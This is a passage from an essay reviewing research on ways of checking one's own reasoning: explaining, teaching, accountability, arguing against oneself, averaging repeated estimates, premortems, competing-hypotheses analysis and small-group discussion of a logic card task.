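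Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found three studies that compared explaining correct information with explaining one's own reasoning before learning whether it was right. In all three, explaining correct information taught people to solve problems better. In one, five-year-olds either explained the correct solution after trying a problem, explained their own solution before hearing whether it was right, or solved the problems without explaining. Children who explained their own solutions did no better than those who explained nothing. Their solutions were often wrong, so they spent the time justifying wrong answers.

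Adults may be better than five-year-olds at noticing that a reason doesn't work, but anyone who holds a mistaken belief and has nothing to check it against faces the same problem. The large average effect on learning therefore doesn't measure the hit rate or false alarm rate of people who check their own reasoning.

### Imagined and real listeners

A listener might improve the solver's reasoning even without saying anything, because the solver has to work out what someone else would find unclear. Research on learning by teaching tests this, though it also mostly measures later learning. In the 2019 article that ranks forms of explaining by how much the teacher and student interact, Kobayashi also reanalysed earlier experiments that compared students who taught what they had studied with students who only studied it.

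Students who made a video or wrote an explanation without having expected to teach gained 0.23 over those who only studied, based on just two comparisons. Students who knew while studying that they would make a video or write an explanation gained 0.48, based on 12 comparisons. Those who expected to teach someone face to face, and then did, gained 0.84, based on four.

The first increase in these figures came from students knowing in advance that they would have to explain, since the audience was equally remote in both cases. Knowing helped even students who never got to teach. The effect was 0.27 when students expected to teach by video or in writing and 0.50 when they expected to teach face to face. Only the increase from 0.48 to 0.84 reflects a more real audience, and it compares different experiments with different materials. The four face-to-face results also varied widely.

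Kobayashi (2024) later pooled 39 studies and found an even larger difference. Teaching had an effect of 0.48 when students had expected to teach, and −0.02 when they hadn't. Among students who expected to teach, those who did so learned more than those who never taught (0.38, from 14 studies). It therefore makes sense to tell colleagues before they start an analysis that they will be asked to explain it. A surprise request may bring little benefit to the person explaining, although it could still help the listener.

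Experiments that directly compare explaining to others with explaining to oneself have found advantages for each. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds learned to continue patterns and then explained the solutions either to themselves or to their mothers, who simply listened. The two groups did about equally well on problems like the ones they had seen, but the children who had explained to their mothers did better on new kinds of problem (d = 0.70). In another experiment, university students who explained a text to themselves learned much more than those who explained it to a camera. However, the students who explained to themselves did so throughout their reading, while the others could explain only once, at the end.

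### When an imagined listener doesn't help

Explaining to an imagined listener produced large gains in early experiments. In 2013, Logan Fiorella and Richard Mayer had students learn about the Doppler effect, the change in a sound's pitch as its source moves past. Students who then recorded a short lecture did better than a control group on an immediate test (d = 0.82), and the advantage was almost the same on a delayed test in another experiment (d = 0.79).

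Several later experiments did not reproduce this. Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction*, reviewed 25 articles and found many null results and some negative ones. In one unpublished experiment, also on the Doppler effect, students who recorded a video lesson understood the material less well than students who restudied it (d = 0.62 in favour of restudying). Experiments in which students taught a procedure, such as finding the fault in an electrical circuit, almost never showed a benefit.

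In two experiments that the review describes, students explained a worked example over a webcam to a real person, who only listened. They did worse on later problems than students who studied the example again, by 0.70 on new kinds of problem in one experiment and 0.60 overall in the other. Explaining to an imagined person neither helped nor harmed. The students with a real listener may have done worse because a silent stranger made them nervous. They were more physiologically aroused, but their arousal did not account for how much they learned.

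Explaining aloud generally works better than explaining in writing. *Learning by writing explanations* (Lachner, Jacob and Hoogerheide, 2020) found no benefit from writing an explanation, either for oneself or for a fictitious student, in a laboratory experiment with 147 people. In a second experiment, with 50 people, writing for oneself worked better than writing for a fictitious student. When the researchers combined their results with earlier ones, the average effect of explaining to a fictitious student was only 0.22, and it was larger for spoken explanations. A writer has to think about wording and structure as well as the subject, which may leave less attention for the reasoning.

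Part of the benefit may also come from recalling the material, which doesn't require a listener. In one experiment, students who gave a lesson from memory did about as well as students who wrote down everything they could remember. Both groups did better than students who read a prepared lesson aloud, much as a presenter reads out finished slides. Other experiments found that explaining was better than recalling, so recall probably doesn't account for the whole benefit.

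Two other findings relate more directly to criticism. In one pair of experiments, students who explained a text to an imagined person did not understand it better than other students, but they judged their own understanding more accurately. In another, students learned more when they explained halfway through their reading than at the end, and the researchers attributed the difference to students noticing what they hadn't understood. Explaining can therefore show people what to review, if they still have the material and the time.

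### Having to answer for a decision

Outside education, the nearest equivalent is accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to somebody. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that the effect of accountability depends mostly on what people know about the audience and when they learn they will have to answer to it.

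People who have to explain themselves to an audience tend to move towards its view if they know it, which saves them the trouble of working out their own. Those who have already committed themselves look for ways to defend what they did. People are most likely to criticise their own reasoning when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. Lerner and Tetlock add that the audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for reasons, and should care more about how people reached the decision than about whether it turned out well.

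Not knowing the audience's views helps because the solver can't tailor the argument to them. Someone preparing to defend a sales forecast to a finance director whose opinions they don't know has to think about why the forecast might be too high and why it might be too low. If they know the director wants a high number, they will probably prepare reasons for a high number.

Even under good conditions, people who think more carefully can still focus on the wrong things. In an experiment by Tetlock and a colleague, people predicted a student's grades from how many hours the student studied, along with several irrelevant facts. The irrelevant facts made everyone's predictions less extreme than they should have been, and the effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their predictions. Accountability made people use more of the information but didn't make them better at telling which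 information mattered.

Research on accountability and research on teaching both suggest telling solvers in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning. People who learn by teaching seem to benefit from having a real student, at least face to face. For judgments, however, it matters more that solvers don't know the audience's opinion than that the audience is real.

### The rubber duck

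In rubber duck debugging, a programmer who can't find a fault in some code explains the code line by line to a toy duck, which serves as an imagined listener. The idea comes from a story in *The Pragmatic Programmer*, a book on software development. It is appealing as a test of explanation alone because the duck gives no feedback.

Six of the software developers interviewed for *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) praised the technique of explaining a problem to an inanimate object. One recalled a professor who would answer questions about an assignment only after the student had explained the problem to a teddy bear. Three developers preferred a real person but still found that stating the problem often brought the insight they needed. One developer attributed the benefit to "preparing to explain it to someone else as if they have no idea", which fits the finding that expecting to teach is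 useful in itself.

People are probably more likely to report explaining a problem to a rubber duck when it helped. Explaining also involves stopping, going back to the start and reading each line again, and any of these alone might be enough to solve the problem.

Controlled evidence is scarce. The closest experiment is *Robot Duck Debugging* (Parreira, Gillet and Leite, 2023), in which 101 people thought aloud while working on a logic quiz and an open-ended question. Some spoke to a giant rubber duck and others to a robot that looked at them, nodded and made sounds such as "hmm". The robot's responses were timed either by a simple rule or by a model trained on human conversations. Neither version of the robot improved performance compared with the duck.

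The result suggests that signs of attention add little, but it doesn't show whether having a duck helps, because everyone had something to talk to. The tasks did not involve code, and the participants were thinking aloud, not necessarily explaining. A proper test of the technique would compare programmers who explain faulty code to a duck with programmers who silently reread it for the same amount of time.

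According to an article from the University of Sydney (2025), some researchers now propose replacing the rubber duck with a chatbot that goes through the code with the programmer and suggests fixes. That may well be more useful, but it is a different procedure, because the chatbot is a second critic with its own hit rate and false alarm rate.

### How explaining can mislead

Explaining a claim can make it more believable, which is the danger most relevant to someone checking an argument. In 1980 the psychologists Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave students two case studies that suggested a link between taking risks and being a good firefighter. Some students read that risk-takers did better and others that they did worse. The researchers then told many of them that the cases were invented, but these students still believed in the link they had read about. The results suggested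 that this was partly because they had thought up an explanation for the link, such as "a firefighter has to act boldly", that still made sense without the case studies.

Explanation does not always have this effect. Isler and Yilmaz cite a 1987 experiment in which having to justify answers made people less overconfident. The effect may depend on whether people are explaining why something is true or preparing to be questioned about it. In either case, feeling that you have reasoned carefully is a poor guide to how well you have reasoned. In Isler and Yilmaz's own experiment, people told to rely on reason over emotion reported relying on reason far more than the control groups did (d = 0.93), but their scores were almost identical (d = 0.01).

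Explaining also encourages people to look for a general pattern, which impairs learning when the pattern has exceptions. Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder tested this in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013). Participants learned to sort items into two categories, such as two types of vehicle. When a rule fitted most of the items but not all of them, people who explained why each item belonged in its category learned the categories less well than people who didn't. They kept using the rule instead of learning the exceptions.

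A programmer who explains what a function is supposed to do can make the same mistake. "It sorts the customers by date" may describe the code well in general but leave out what happens when a customer has no date. Faults in an argument are often of this kind, so a smooth general explanation is likely to miss them.

Explaining makes some judgments worse because the reasons that are easiest to put into words are not the ones that matter. In a 1991 experiment, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams agreed fairly well with experts' ratings (a correlation of 0.55). Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was 0.11. There is no proof that one jam is better than another, and a student who can think of something to say about texture may give it too much weight.

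Trying to explain how something works can reduce overconfidence. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth". They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to write a full explanation of how each one works. When people rated their understanding again, the ratings fell, because they had mistaken knowing what a device does and seeing its parts for knowing how it works.

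Philip Fernbach and colleagues applied this to politics in 2013. Participants who tried to explain step by step how a policy, such as tradable permits for carbon emissions, would produce its effects became less sure that they understood it and took less extreme positions. Those who listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate. The result suggested that asking people to explain how a policy works is a simple way to make them reconsider their position on it.

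The finding that explaining policies makes people's positions more moderate has not held up well. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated two of the experiments in 2021, in three studies with about 1,050 people. Participants again reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions did not become more moderate. People who gave reasons for their views came to hold them more strongly. Even the original result would not have shown that explaining improved anyone's judgment, because a more moderate position is not necessarily more accurate.

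### Using an explanation as a check

The following procedure combines these findings. The experiments tested its parts separately, several of them only on students learning from texts, so the value of the whole procedure is a guess.

1. Before starting on the problem, arrange to explain it to someone who knows the subject and whose opinion you don't know. Tell them you want to go through how you reached the answer. If nobody is available, speak to an imagined listener, and expect less from it.

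2. Explain while you are still working, before you have committed yourself to an answer and while you can still go back to the sources. Speak from memory or from rough notes, because reading out a finished text requires no new thinking.

3. At each step, give the reason why it follows. Then put the result back into the original problem. In the bat-and-ball problem, that rules out 10 cents however convincing the explanation sounded.

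4. Check calculations and special cases separately. For a general claim, write down the cases that fit it least well and work through them one at a time.

5. Name the most tempting alternative answer and say what is wrong with it. If you can't find anything wrong with it, you don't yet have a reason to prefer your own. (Writing out a full dialogue with an imagined opponent takes this further, and is a way of arguing against oneself.)

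6. Change the answer only when you can point to a particular fault. If you have found something you can't explain, treat it as a place to look again. A right answer can come with a poor explanation, and giving it up for that reason alone would spoil it.

The most common sign that an explanation has failed is that it only retells what you did. Another is that you could give almost the same explanation, word for word, for a wrong answer. Feeling surer at the end without having checked anything new is also a bad sign. If you know the listener's opinion and your answer has moved towards it, you may have shaped the explanation to please them.

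Recording your answers before and after explaining, on problems whose right answers you will later learn, is a better check than any of these signs. If your answers almost never change, explaining takes time without correcting anything, although it may still help you remember the material. If they change from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, you are reacting to how hard the answer was to explain and not to real faults. If silently rechecking for the same time corrects as many mistakes, there is no reason to explain. Errors that remain after both explaining and rechecking are probably ones you can't see from your own point of view, and explaining them again to the same silent listener is unlikely to help.

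## Arguing against oneself

Explaining an answer mostly produces reasons for it, so people who argue against their answer should catch more errors. They may also mistake more right answers for wrong ones, because people looking for a fault may convince themselves that they have found one. Psychologists have tested several ways of arguing against oneself, but they mostly measured bias or the size of errors in estimates. Few counted how many wrong answers people corrected.

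### Considering the opposite

The best-known instruction is to ask whether you would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. It comes from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which reports two experiments with 150 people. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. People usually find more fault with the study that contradicts them, and can finish more convinced than before. The researchers told some participants to ask themselves the question at each step, and others to be as fair as a juror.

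Asking people to be fair made little difference, but people who imagined the opposite result judged the two studies much more evenly. In the other experiment, people testing an impression of someone's personality chose less one-sided questions when they had considered the opposite. People who are told to be fair probably think they already are, while imagining the opposite result gives them a specific comparison to make. A manager reading a forecast of rising sales can ask whether the method would still seem sound if it had predicted a fall.

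Neither experiment had an answer key. They measured whether people held both sides to the same standard, and someone can do that and still reach the wrong conclusion.

In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested whether a version of the instruction reduces anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number just mentioned. Car experts estimated the value of a used car after hearing a suggested price that was either high or low. Those who first listed arguments against the suggested price were less influenced by it.

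Asking for too many objections can backfire. In a 2002 experiment by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, people listed either two or ten ways in which a historical battle could have ended differently. Those asked for ten found it hard and saw the real outcome as more inevitable. It is therefore better to aim for two or three good objections than a long list, and running out of objections is weak evidence that an answer is right.

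### Guessing twice and taking the average

Numerical estimates allow a more exact test, because researchers can measure how far each one is from the truth. Suppose the true value is 100 and your first guess is 130. If your second guess is 80, the average is 105, which is closer than either guess. If your second guess is 120, the average is 125, which is better than your first guess but no better than picking one of the two at random, since their errors of 30 and 20 also average 25. Averaging helps much more when the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, which researchers call bracketing.

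The second guess can be further from the truth than the first and still help. If the first guess is too high by an amount e, the average of the two is more accurate than the first guess whenever the second is less than e above the truth or less than 3e below it. If the true value is 100 and the first guess is 130, any second guess between 10 and 130 improves the estimate. If the first guess is 102, the second has to fall between 94 and 102. Contradicting yourself is therefore likely to help only when your first guess was far off.

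In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. They scored each person by mean squared error, the average of the squared distances from the truth. Averaging the two guesses reduced this error by about 8 per cent when the second guess came immediately and about 18 per cent when it came three weeks later.

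Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 471 people who guessed again immediately and 140 who waited three weeks. Averaging the two guesses reduced squared error, compared with the first guess alone, by 8 per cent in the immediate group and 10 per cent in the delayed group. Averaging clearly helped, but waiting added almost nothing. An 8 per cent reduction is small in practice, because it only takes a typical miss from about 24 percentage points to about 23. The second guesses were worse than the first on average, so anyone who replaced the first guess with the second would usually have lost accuracy.

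In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half then had to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether those reasons meant it was too high or too low, and estimate again. The others made a second estimate without these instructions. Herzog and Hertwig also calculated the result of averaging each student's first estimate with another student's.

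| What the first estimate is averaged with | Typical reduction in error | Estimates on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's plain second guess | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| The same person's guess after arguing against the first | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another person's first guess | 7.1% | 17.6% |

On these figures, arguing against yourself gives a little over half the benefit of asking someone else. The other person only supplied a number, so the result doesn't show how an imagined critic compares with a real one who explains what is wrong. About a quarter of the students who argued against their estimates became less accurate.

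The advantage of arguing against oneself over simply guessing again depends on how one measures it. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, noticed that students who just guessed again repeated their first answer 20 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for those told to assume that answer was wrong. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the improvement on every question and taken each student's median, the middle value. Unchanged answers pull that median towards zero.

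Suppose one student's error falls by 20 years on each of two questions, rises by 10 on a third, and stays the same on two more. The median improvement is 0. A second student has the same results, except that one of the two unchanged answers improves by 5 years and the other worsens by 5. The median improvement is now 5, although both students improved by an average of 6 years. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, the error fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

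In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) argued that the instruction is meant to overcome people's reluctance to change their answers, so a measure that reflects this is reasonable. They accepted that the advantage of arguing against oneself depends on the measure. Someone who only wants to be closer to the truth has little reason to prefer the measure that showed the advantage.

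A later experiment was inconclusive. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) asked 285 people questions about animals, such as how long a giant panda's pregnancy lasts. Among people who argued against their first estimate, averaging their two estimates reduced the typical error for 44 per cent and increased it for 34 per cent. As a group, they did no better than people who just guessed again, unless the analysis excluded the fifth of participants with the largest gains and the fifth with the largest losses.

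Another group thought of two similar animals, estimated their values, and used those to revise the first estimate. Fewer of these people changed their typical error, but 29 per cent reduced it and only 11 per cent increased it. They beat the people who just guessed again, although this time the advantage shrank when the analysis left out the extremes. The method may be safer because it gives people something new to reason from and doesn't require them to treat a good estimate as wrong.

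Arguing against an estimate also did not make people more realistic about their uncertainty. Gomilsek and colleagues asked participants for a range around each estimate that would contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The ranges contained it only about a third of the time, both before and after they argued against the estimate.

In all the groups, averaging with another person's estimate beat averaging with one's own second estimate in about 50 per cent of comparisons and lost in about 43 per cent. Another person's estimate is especially useful to someone who already knows the subject well. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, asked people how many asterisks had just appeared on a screen. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, each person's guesses were so similar that averaging them no longer helped, but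 averaging across people still did.

Averaging two answers works only when getting closer to the correct one is useful. If someone first thinks the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents and then 5 cents, the average of 7.5 cents is still wrong, so the solver has to choose between the answers.

### Guessing as someone who disagrees

A person can also make the second guess from another point of view. In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022) asked people to imagine a friend whose opinions were very different from their own and answer as that friend. Across five experiments with 6,425 people, they reported that averaging this answer with the person's first guess was more accurate than averaging two ordinary guesses. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*,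 answering as a friend who usually agrees was about as useful as guessing again.

Each of these experiments used no more than 12 questions. If answering as the friend happens to help a lot on two or three of them, the average gain can look reliable, however many people take part, but disappear with different questions. Fiechter (2024), in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, reanalysed the data, allowing the effect to vary between questions, and concluded that the overall benefit was illusory.

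*Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (Van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2025) reports three more experiments by the original researchers, with 2,884 people. Two of the experiments used 120 questions. The two guesses again differed more when people imagined the friend. They fell on opposite sides of the truth 35 to 42 per cent of the time, compared with 18 to 22 per cent for ordinary second guesses. But only one of the three experiments showed a clear overall gain in accuracy.

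The benefit depended on how far off people's first guesses were. The friend's answer was more useful than a plain second guess for only 30 to 37 per cent of the easiest quarter of questions, but for 67 to 73 per cent of the hardest quarter. In the third experiment, where the researchers classified the questions in advance, the figures were 33 per cent for easy questions and 87 per cent for hard ones. This is expected arithmetically, because a contradicting answer can do little to improve a first guess that is already close to the truth.

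Someone making a real estimate doesn't know how far off it is. Van de Calseyde and Efendić suggest that low confidence or a slow answer might identify hard questions, but they did not test this. They also can't tell whether people imagined the friend or just picked a very different number. Picking a very different number is risky near the end of a scale. If someone answers 6 per cent when the truth is 4 per cent, a very different number will almost certainly be higher, and so further from the truth.

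### Writing both sides of a conversation

Many arguments don't have a numerical answer. In *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity*, Zavala and Kuhn (2017) gave young adults information about two candidates for mayor of a troubled city. Half wrote a conversation between two people who supported different candidates, and half wrote an essay evaluating the candidates. Everyone then wrote a script for a television spot supporting their preferred candidate.

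The people who wrote conversations mentioned more of the city's problems and the candidates' proposals than the essay writers did, and connected them more often. They also criticised the proposals more and made more judgments that took several problems into account. According to Medical Xpress' *Imagining dialogue can boost critical thinking* (2017), some of the essay writers treated knowledge as a set of facts that are certain and don't depend on human judgment when they answered a later questionnaire, but none of the conversation writers did. The writing task took no more than an hour.

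Writing a conversation may help because speakers are expected to answer each other. An essay writer can mention an objection and move on, but in a conversation the other candidate's supporter is expected to keep responding. The experiment had no answer key, so it doesn't show that the conversation writers chose the better candidate. It also doesn't show that their criticisms were sound.

No one in the experiment argued with a real opponent either. Zavala and Kuhn cite earlier research in which people examined opposing views more closely in real dialogue than when writing alone, and they suggest that an imagined dialogue could be a substitute. How good a substitute is unknown. A direct test would need a third group who talked to an actual supporter of the other candidate. An imagined opponent also has the writer's own blind spots. Taking the arguments from something a real opponent has written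 should reduce this problem, though the experiment did not try it.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. Before a project begins, its members imagine that it has failed badly, and each writes down reasons for the failure. They then read them out and look for ways to strengthen the plan. The writing stage also works for one person. Asking why the plan failed may produce more criticism than asking whether it could fail, because nobody has to claim that it will fail.

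Klein wrote that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, and cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. That study compared the number and kind of reasons people gave for events and did not check whether the reasons were correct. Treating the event as certain seemed to be what mattered, whether it was in the past or the future.

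In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other techniques, such as listing its pros and cons. The study didn't measure whether the plan would have worked or whether people improved it, so it can't show that the lower confidence was justified. It also didn't compare the premortem with an outsider's review.

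A premortem will produce objections to any plan, including a good one, so its hit rate and false alarm rate are both close to 100 per cent. Someone organising an outdoor event might list rain, a late supplier and a meteorite strike. The list is useful only if the planner can tell which of these risks justify changing the plan.

### Scoring evidence against rival explanations

Intelligence analysts have a more formal procedure, called analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer developed it at the CIA to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists all the plausible hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well can't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst tentatively prefers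 the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, then checks how much that conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence.

In 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem with a known probabilistic answer. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias towards a favoured hypothesis was mixed, and there were signs that it made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

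In a related 2018 paper, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts trained in the method were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly worse at estimating the probability of each hypothesis. A 2020 experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin also found no gain in accuracy. The method made people's probabilities less coherent, meaning that they broke basic rules, such as the rule that the chances of all possible explanations must add up to 100 per cent. The three studies come from overlapping teams, so they are weaker evidence than three independent tests would be.

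A small 2008 study by Paul Lehner and colleagues had a more positive result. The method reduced bias towards a favoured hypothesis, but only among people with no professional experience of intelligence analysis.

One possible reason for the poor results is that counting inconsistencies ignores their strength. Suppose there are two equally plausible hypotheses, A and B, and three items of evidence. Two of the items are half as likely under A as under B (20 per cent against 40). The third has a 50 per cent chance under A and a 2 per cent chance under B. A simple count finds two items against A and one against B, so it favours B. But if the items are independent, the chance of seeing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2 per cent, under A, and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.32 per cent, under B. The evidence therefore favours A by about six to one.

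Heuer warned analysts against relying on the count alone, but the table makes it tempting to do so. The 2018 paper found a more effective remedy that required no arguing. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to make them coherent, then averaging across analysts, reduced the error by 61 per cent.

### Treating your own argument as a stranger's

All these procedures depend on people's ability to judge their own arguments. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) show how lenient that judgment can be in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They gave 237 people five short logic problems and asked for an answer and an argument for each. In a typical problem of this kind, a shop sells apples, none of its apples are organic, and people have to work out what must be true of the shop's fruit. The correct answer is that some of the fruit is not organic, but many people answer that none of the fruit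 is organic.

The participants then saw each problem again with an answer and argument that supposedly came from someone else, and could change their own answer. On one problem, the researchers told participants that they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as another person's. The answer falsely attributed to participants was the correct one if they had answered wrongly, and a common wrong one if they had answered correctly.

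About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. Of those who hadn't, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers and 41 per cent of those for right ones. A second experiment, with 174 people, produced almost the same rates, 69 and 43 per cent.

The second experiment also measured how people treat their own arguments when they know the arguments are theirs. Participants gave a quick answer, then justified it and could change it. On the problem that the researchers later switched, they changed 17 per cent of their wrong answers and 13 per cent of their right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This agrees with the finding described earlier that writing a justification improved first answers little more than looking at them again did.

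Trouche and colleagues offer an explanation based on conversation. When people talk, a weak opening argument does little harm, because the listener's objections show which parts need work. Someone reasoning alone stops at the weak argument because nobody objects.

The experiment has two weaknesses. People who had answered correctly were more likely to notice the switch, so the analysis mostly covers weaker solvers. Discover Magazine's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, an article about the study, adds that some of them may not have been paying attention to the problems or to their own answers. The design also accounts for part of their rise in accuracy from 41 to 62 per cent. The researchers had given the right answer to everyone who had been wrong, so even people who accepted or rejected arguments by tossing a coin would have reached 50 per cent.

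People often advise rereading your work as if a stranger had written it. The experiment supports this only in part, because it changed two things at once. Participants thought that the argument was someone else's and that they had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues point to other research in which people judge arguments more carefully when they disagree with the conclusion. Someone who rereads their own report as if a colleague had written it still agrees with its conclusion.

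It may therefore be better to start from the rival answer. If you have argued that sales will rise, you could imagine that you had concluded they will fall, then reread your argument and ask whether it would change your mind. The participants in these experiments did this unknowingly, and it may not work without the deception. Putting the work away until you have forgotten the details might come closer to reproducing it, although the participants had written their arguments only minutes before.

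Even a reader who was really fooled would make many mistakes. Rejecting an argument in this experiment always meant keeping the opposite answer, so the repair and spoiling rates were both 100 per cent. With a hit rate of 66 per cent and a false alarm rate of 41 per cent, the break-even accuracy is 0.66/(0.66 + 0.41), or about 62 per cent. A solver who is right more often than that would lose accuracy by following the stranger's verdict every time. Outside the experiment, nobody supplies the right answer. If only half of the rejected wrong answers lead to right ones, the break-even accuracy falls to about 45 per cent. If a step in your argument no longer convinces you on rereading, that is a reason to check it against the facts or ask someone else about it before you change the answer.

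## Discussing the problem with a partner or a small group

A real partner can raise objections that a person reasoning alone would miss. Small groups do far better than individuals on some problems, and the best-known example is the card task.

### From 9 to 75 per cent

In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the card task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Three of the 32 individuals (9 per cent) chose the right cards, compared with 15 of the 20 groups (75 per cent). Seven of the ten groups that discussed the task from the start solved it, as did eight of the ten whose members answered alone before discussing it.

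Groups would beat individuals even if they only adopted a correct answer that one member already had. Under this rule, known as "truth wins", if each person has a 9 per cent chance of solving the task, 38 per cent of groups of five (1 − 0.91⁵) and 43 per cent of groups of six (1 − 0.91⁶) should succeed. The table compares these figures with those predicted by two stricter rules.

| What the group needs in order to succeed | Groups of five | Groups of six |
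|---|---|---|
| One member with the right answer (truth wins) | 38% | 43% |
| Two members with the right answer | 7% | 10% |
| More than half the members | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The real groups did better than all three predictions. If truth wins fully explained the results and 9 per cent of students could solve the task alone, 15 or more of the 20 groups would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. But the 9 per cent is based on only three people who solved it. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 25 per cent, and if it were 21 to 24 per cent, truth wins would predict the observed success rate of 75 per cent.

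Some groups found the answer although none of their members had chosen it alone, which is better evidence that discussion adds something. This can happen when members each supply part of the solution. One may see that the 4 doesn't need turning and another that the 7 does, and together those points correct the tempting answer of A and 4.

The two later comparisons found smaller gains. In one, the share of right answers rose from 9 per cent among people working alone to 50 per cent in groups, a rise that truth wins would produce only in groups of seven or eight. In the other, it rose from 20 to 63 per cent. Truth wins predicts 59 per cent for groups of four and 67 per cent for groups of five in that case, so the spread of right answers from members who already had them is enough to explain the gain.

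### Five hundred recorded chats

Most experiments record only what a group decided. In *DeliData*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2021) published the full text of 500 online conversations about the card task. Nearly all of the 1,579 participants were paid online workers. They answered alone, chatted for a few minutes in groups of two to five, and then answered again without having to agree.

The share of fully correct answers rose from 11 to 33 per cent, close to the roughly 30 per cent that "truth wins" predicts for groups of three. But truth wins does not explain how the groups improved. When exactly one member had started with the right answer, that person convinced at least one other in only 35 per cent of chats. In 43.8 per cent of the groups where somebody ended with the right answer, nobody had started with it.

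The 35 per cent is far below the rate in face-to-face groups, where researchers have found persuasion to be nearly certain. People in the chats could leave without settling anything, and some hardly took part. In 18 pilot groups, volunteers from a university psychology department wrote more messages, and their share of right answers rose from 19 to 57 per cent.

The 43.8 per cent may overstate how much the groups worked out together. Everyone attempted the task twice, and no comparison group did so without a chat, so some people may have corrected their answers on their own.

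In 4 per cent of the chats, the group talked someone out of the right answer. Probably only about 30 per cent of chats had a member who started with the right answer, so the rate among those would be roughly one in eight.

In a later analysis of the same chats, Karadzhov and colleagues found that groups improved more when their members started with more varied answers. Variety predicted improvement better than whether anyone had started with the right answer, and group size made no further difference after controlling for variety. Groups also considered more solutions when members asked each other for reasons. The correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.26 for asking which solution to choose and almost zero for remarks about how to run the discussion. These are only associations, and a group may ask more questions because it is already doing well.

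People rarely disagreed openly. Karadzhov and colleagues classed 2,048 of about 14,000 messages as agreement and 111 as disagreement. People may have expressed their doubts by asking questions or proposing another answer.

Agreement at the end was a poor sign that a group was right. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, examined 100 of the groups and found that 11 ended in full agreement on the right cards and 13 on a wrong set. Shao counted members who never posted a message, about a fifth of participants, as keeping their first answer. Among groups where everyone posted, about half agreed.

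Shao also had AI models replay the discussions, giving each model one participant's starting answer. In the groups where every person had spoken, the models reached full agreement 85 per cent of the time in an ordinary chat mode and 96 per cent in a mode that reasons at length. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the models in the reasoning mode still almost always agreed, but in 74 per cent of groups they agreed on a wrong answer. A meeting rehearsed with AI models standing in for the participants will therefore probably produce more agreement than the real one.

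### Arguments or confidence?

A group member with the right answer may persuade the others because the argument is good, or just because people who are right tend to sound sure. If confidence is what persuades people, discussion will also spread wrong answers that someone holds firmly. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tried to separate the effects of argument and confidence in four experiments, reported in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*.

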